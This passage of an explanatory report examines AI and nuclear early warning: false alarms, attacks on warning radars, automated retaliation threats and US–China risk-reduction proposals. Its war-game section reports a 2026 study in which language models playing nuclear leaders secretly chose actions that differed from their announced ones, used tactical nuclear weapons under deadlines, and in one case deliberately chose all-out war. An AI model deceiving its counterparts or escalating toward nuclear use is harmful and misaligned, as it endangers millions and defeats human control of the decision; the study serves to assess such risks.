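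There is also evidence of caution in China. In 2021 an expert writing in the armed forces' newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have such a system. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces.

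Richter and Tom acknowledge that nobody can judge with high confidence from public sources whether China has a two-sensor rule. Technical journals are a poor place to look for one, since engineers write about detectors, not about what a leader must hear before ordering a launch. Better evidence of such a rule would be a Chinese system that assessed satellite and radar data separately, or one in which the combined assessment was only advisory.

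China keeps most of its warheads in storage, which is a further safeguard for now because a false alarm in peacetime could lead to the launch of only the few missiles that already carry warheads. The danger would increase in a crisis, as crews armed more missiles.

### Attacks on warning sensors in a conventional war

A conventional war can damage early warning even if nobody intends to start a nuclear war. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia, part of Russia's nuclear early-warning network. Like Ukraine's later attack on Russian airbases, this strike would have been more alarming if the United States had carried it out, because it could have been preparation for a missile attack.

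Both countries have treated such attacks as exceptionally serious. Russia's published nuclear doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response among the conditions that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might justify a nuclear response.

An attacker may still have an ordinary military reason to hit early-warning satellites. American infrared satellites also warn troops of short-range missiles, so an enemy in a regional war could want to blind the satellites to help its conventional missiles get through. Jiang (2026) considers how AI adds to this entanglement of nuclear forces with space and computer networks.

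Losing a sensor makes the next alarm harder to judge. If a country loses its radar coverage in one direction, it can no longer confirm satellite reports from that direction. Its officers must then either accept alarms from one kind of sensor, which are much less reliable, or risk missing an attack. They are also more likely to expect an attack, because someone has just destroyed the radar. A program trained on data from the complete network could also perform worse with part of the network missing, just when people most needed it.

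AI could help by quickly working out whether a radar that has stopped transmitting data has suffered a power failure, a cyberattack or a missile strike. But knowing the cause wouldn't be enough to determine what an attacker planned to do next.

### War games and simulated crises

There is little evidence about how machine speed affects human decisions in a crisis. In a war game that the RAND Corporation ran and reported in 2020, people commanded forces that included many autonomous systems, and the speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was a single game about conventional forces, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how often it would.

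Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, has much more data, but it comes from language models instead of people. In his 2026 study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear states in 21 games lasting 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

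Nine of the 21 games had no stated deadline, and the other 12 had a fixed final turn. Payne scored each action on a scale where 125 is a nuclear signal such as an alert, 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 is a threat of strategic nuclear strikes and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: median of the highest level reached | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2: games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
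| GPT-5.2: games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: median of the highest level reached | About 850 | About 850 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: games won against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Times any model reached all-out nuclear war | 0 | 3 |

The deadline drastically changed GPT-5.2's behavior but hardly affected how far Claude escalated. Half of the games with a deadline ended within two turns of the limit, and in some of those, a model that was about to lose took a nuclear gamble. In a scenario built around fear of a first strike, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn.

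GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached that level twice because the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. The opponent saw the action but was not told it was an accident. At least one such accident happened in 86% of the games, so a player that escalated close to the limit risked starting an all-out war it had not chosen.

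These deadlines are different from a short decision time. The models could reason at length on every turn, but there was a known last turn, after which a losing position would become final. That resembles the situation of a president who must launch before impact or lose the silos, and it is weaker evidence about a president who has fewer minutes to think. The deadline games also used different scenarios, some of which raised the stakes, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

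The results may not carry over to people either. No model made even a symbolic concession in any game, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions in 1962. Payne also cites a study by Lamparth and others in which language models responded significantly more aggressively than national security experts to the same crisis between the United States and China. Newer models have since replaced all three models he tested. His results support the narrower conclusion that testing an AI adviser without time pressure can be a poor guide to what it will recommend as a deadline approaches.

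### Threats of automated retaliation

Shorter decision times can frighten a government, but a government may also shorten them on purpose to frighten its opponent. The opponent may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war that would destroy their own country. The threat is more believable if a machine will launch automatically when the opponent crosses a stated line, because the launch then doesn't depend on a leader's decision.

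Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find a nuclear threat more believable when an automated system would carry it out. They ran survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warns NATO countries not to help Estonia in certain ways. Each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of the warning: an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

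Participants found both explicit threats more credible than the ambiguous one and were more willing to give in to them. All three studies also found some evidence that automated threats were more credible or effective than explicit threats under human control, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence somewhat inconsistent.

The threats had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with the ambiguous threat, the automated threat made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support military spending more, and support nuclear disarmament less. The public also thought an automated threat was more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use than one under human control, although the members of parliament did not.

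A survey can't show what a government would do in a real crisis, and the participants knew that Estonia was safe. Leaders also have political reasons to avoid such systems. Singer cites a figure that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". But the experiments identify a reason for automating retaliation that is unrelated to speed or accuracy. A leader could want the system because it is hard to stop, which would also make it harder to prevent retaliation after a false alarm.

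### The case that better warning calms a crisis

Schelling's argument also suggests that governments can make a crisis safer by reducing the advantage of striking first, or by giving each other better evidence that nobody is about to strike.

Good early warning provides some of that evidence whenever it detects nothing. In a severe crisis with a 1% chance of attack, silence from a system that detects 99% of attacks lowers the chance that one is under way to about 0.01%. Raising the detection rate to 99.9% would lower it by another factor of ten. Better detection did almost nothing to make an alarm more believable in the earlier calculations, but it makes silence much more reassuring. This may be the best reason to want AI in early warning during a crisis. (Nobody could verify such a detection rate for a large attack, however, and a quiet screen can't show whether the enemy will launch in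 ten minutes.)

The historical record is also encouraging. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that started by accident. They also cite a 1995 article in which the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three wars since 1816 that a state had started mainly because it feared an imminent attack. Leaders may be more reluctant to strike first than the arithmetic suggests, although few of those wars involved nuclear weapons and none involved decisions within minutes.

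Secure forces are a more dependable reason for calm, because a country whose submarines will survive an attack gains little by hurrying, however fast its opponent is. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from an enemy with superintelligent AI. Decoys, movement and concealment are cheap compared with finding every missile.

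China's position is less secure than America's. Stanciuc puts its arsenal at about 620 warheads. If a first strike destroyed 95% of them, 31 would be left, which should be enough to deter almost any attacker. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the United States plans a large expansion of its air and missile defences, called the Golden Dome. Even if these defences could not stop a full Chinese attack, they might stop 31 warheads, or Beijing might fear that they could.

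China has responded by enlarging and spreading out its forces, and the US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) interprets the growth as an old strategy adapted to a new main adversary rather than a race to match the United States. If so, a larger force could make China less worried about its forces surviving a first strike. The roughly 320 new silos could have the opposite effect, because they are fixed targets and launching on warning is the surest way for China to avoid losing the missiles in them.

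The calming argument therefore works best for a country that already trusts its ability to retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries without that trust to be the most tempted by risky automation. AI that improves early warning could make American leaders more patient, but if the United States also uses AI to hunt for mobile missiles, Chinese leaders could become less patient. The two programs might use much of the same satellite data, and China would struggle to tell them apart.

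### Launch notices, shared data and hotlines

Governments can also reduce the danger by agreement, and the most useful agreements take effect before an alarm sounds. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile. Russia and China signed a similar agreement in 2009. The United States and China have no equivalent treaty, although China notified Washington before its 2024 test in the Pacific. Giving notice takes little effort, but the notice must reach the right crew, as Russia found in 1995, and it doesn't help with an alarm caused by sunlight or a faulty chip.

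Sharing warning data could help with those false alarms. At the end of 1999, when Russia and the United States feared computer failures from the date change, officers from both countries watched for missile launches together at a temporary centre in Colorado. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but they never did. In the example above, B could have shown A that B's sensors had detected no launch. A would still have wondered whether B was lying, since an attacker would offer the same reassurance. B's data would be more convincing if A could check the raw readings, or if the suspected missile came from a third country and neither A nor B had a reason to deceive the other.

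A hotline helps only if the other side answers. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University said that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A delay that long would far exceed the 11 minutes A would have had in the example.

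In September 2026, two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts published proposals on AI. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only people should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or important infrastructure. Jiang proposed bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons and on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

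Political conditions for cooperation are mixed. Perry World House notes that New START has no successor and that the 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, but thinks the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for cooperation than either subject alone. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argues that the United States and China could agree on measures to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military technology. In May 2026 their leaders agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* doubts that the dialogue's next phase can produce a mechanism for managing crises.

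In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Chinese experts Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) also call a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and recommend agreeing on red lines instead. They warn that governments may increasingly mistake technical failures for hostile acts. The September proposals would address that danger in cyberspace and in the launch decision, but they don't mention automatic precautions such as sending up bombers or moving missiles. A rule that only people may order precautions visible to the other side would fill part of that gap. In the example, it would restore the three-minute pause before each reaction without slowing the detection of a real attack.
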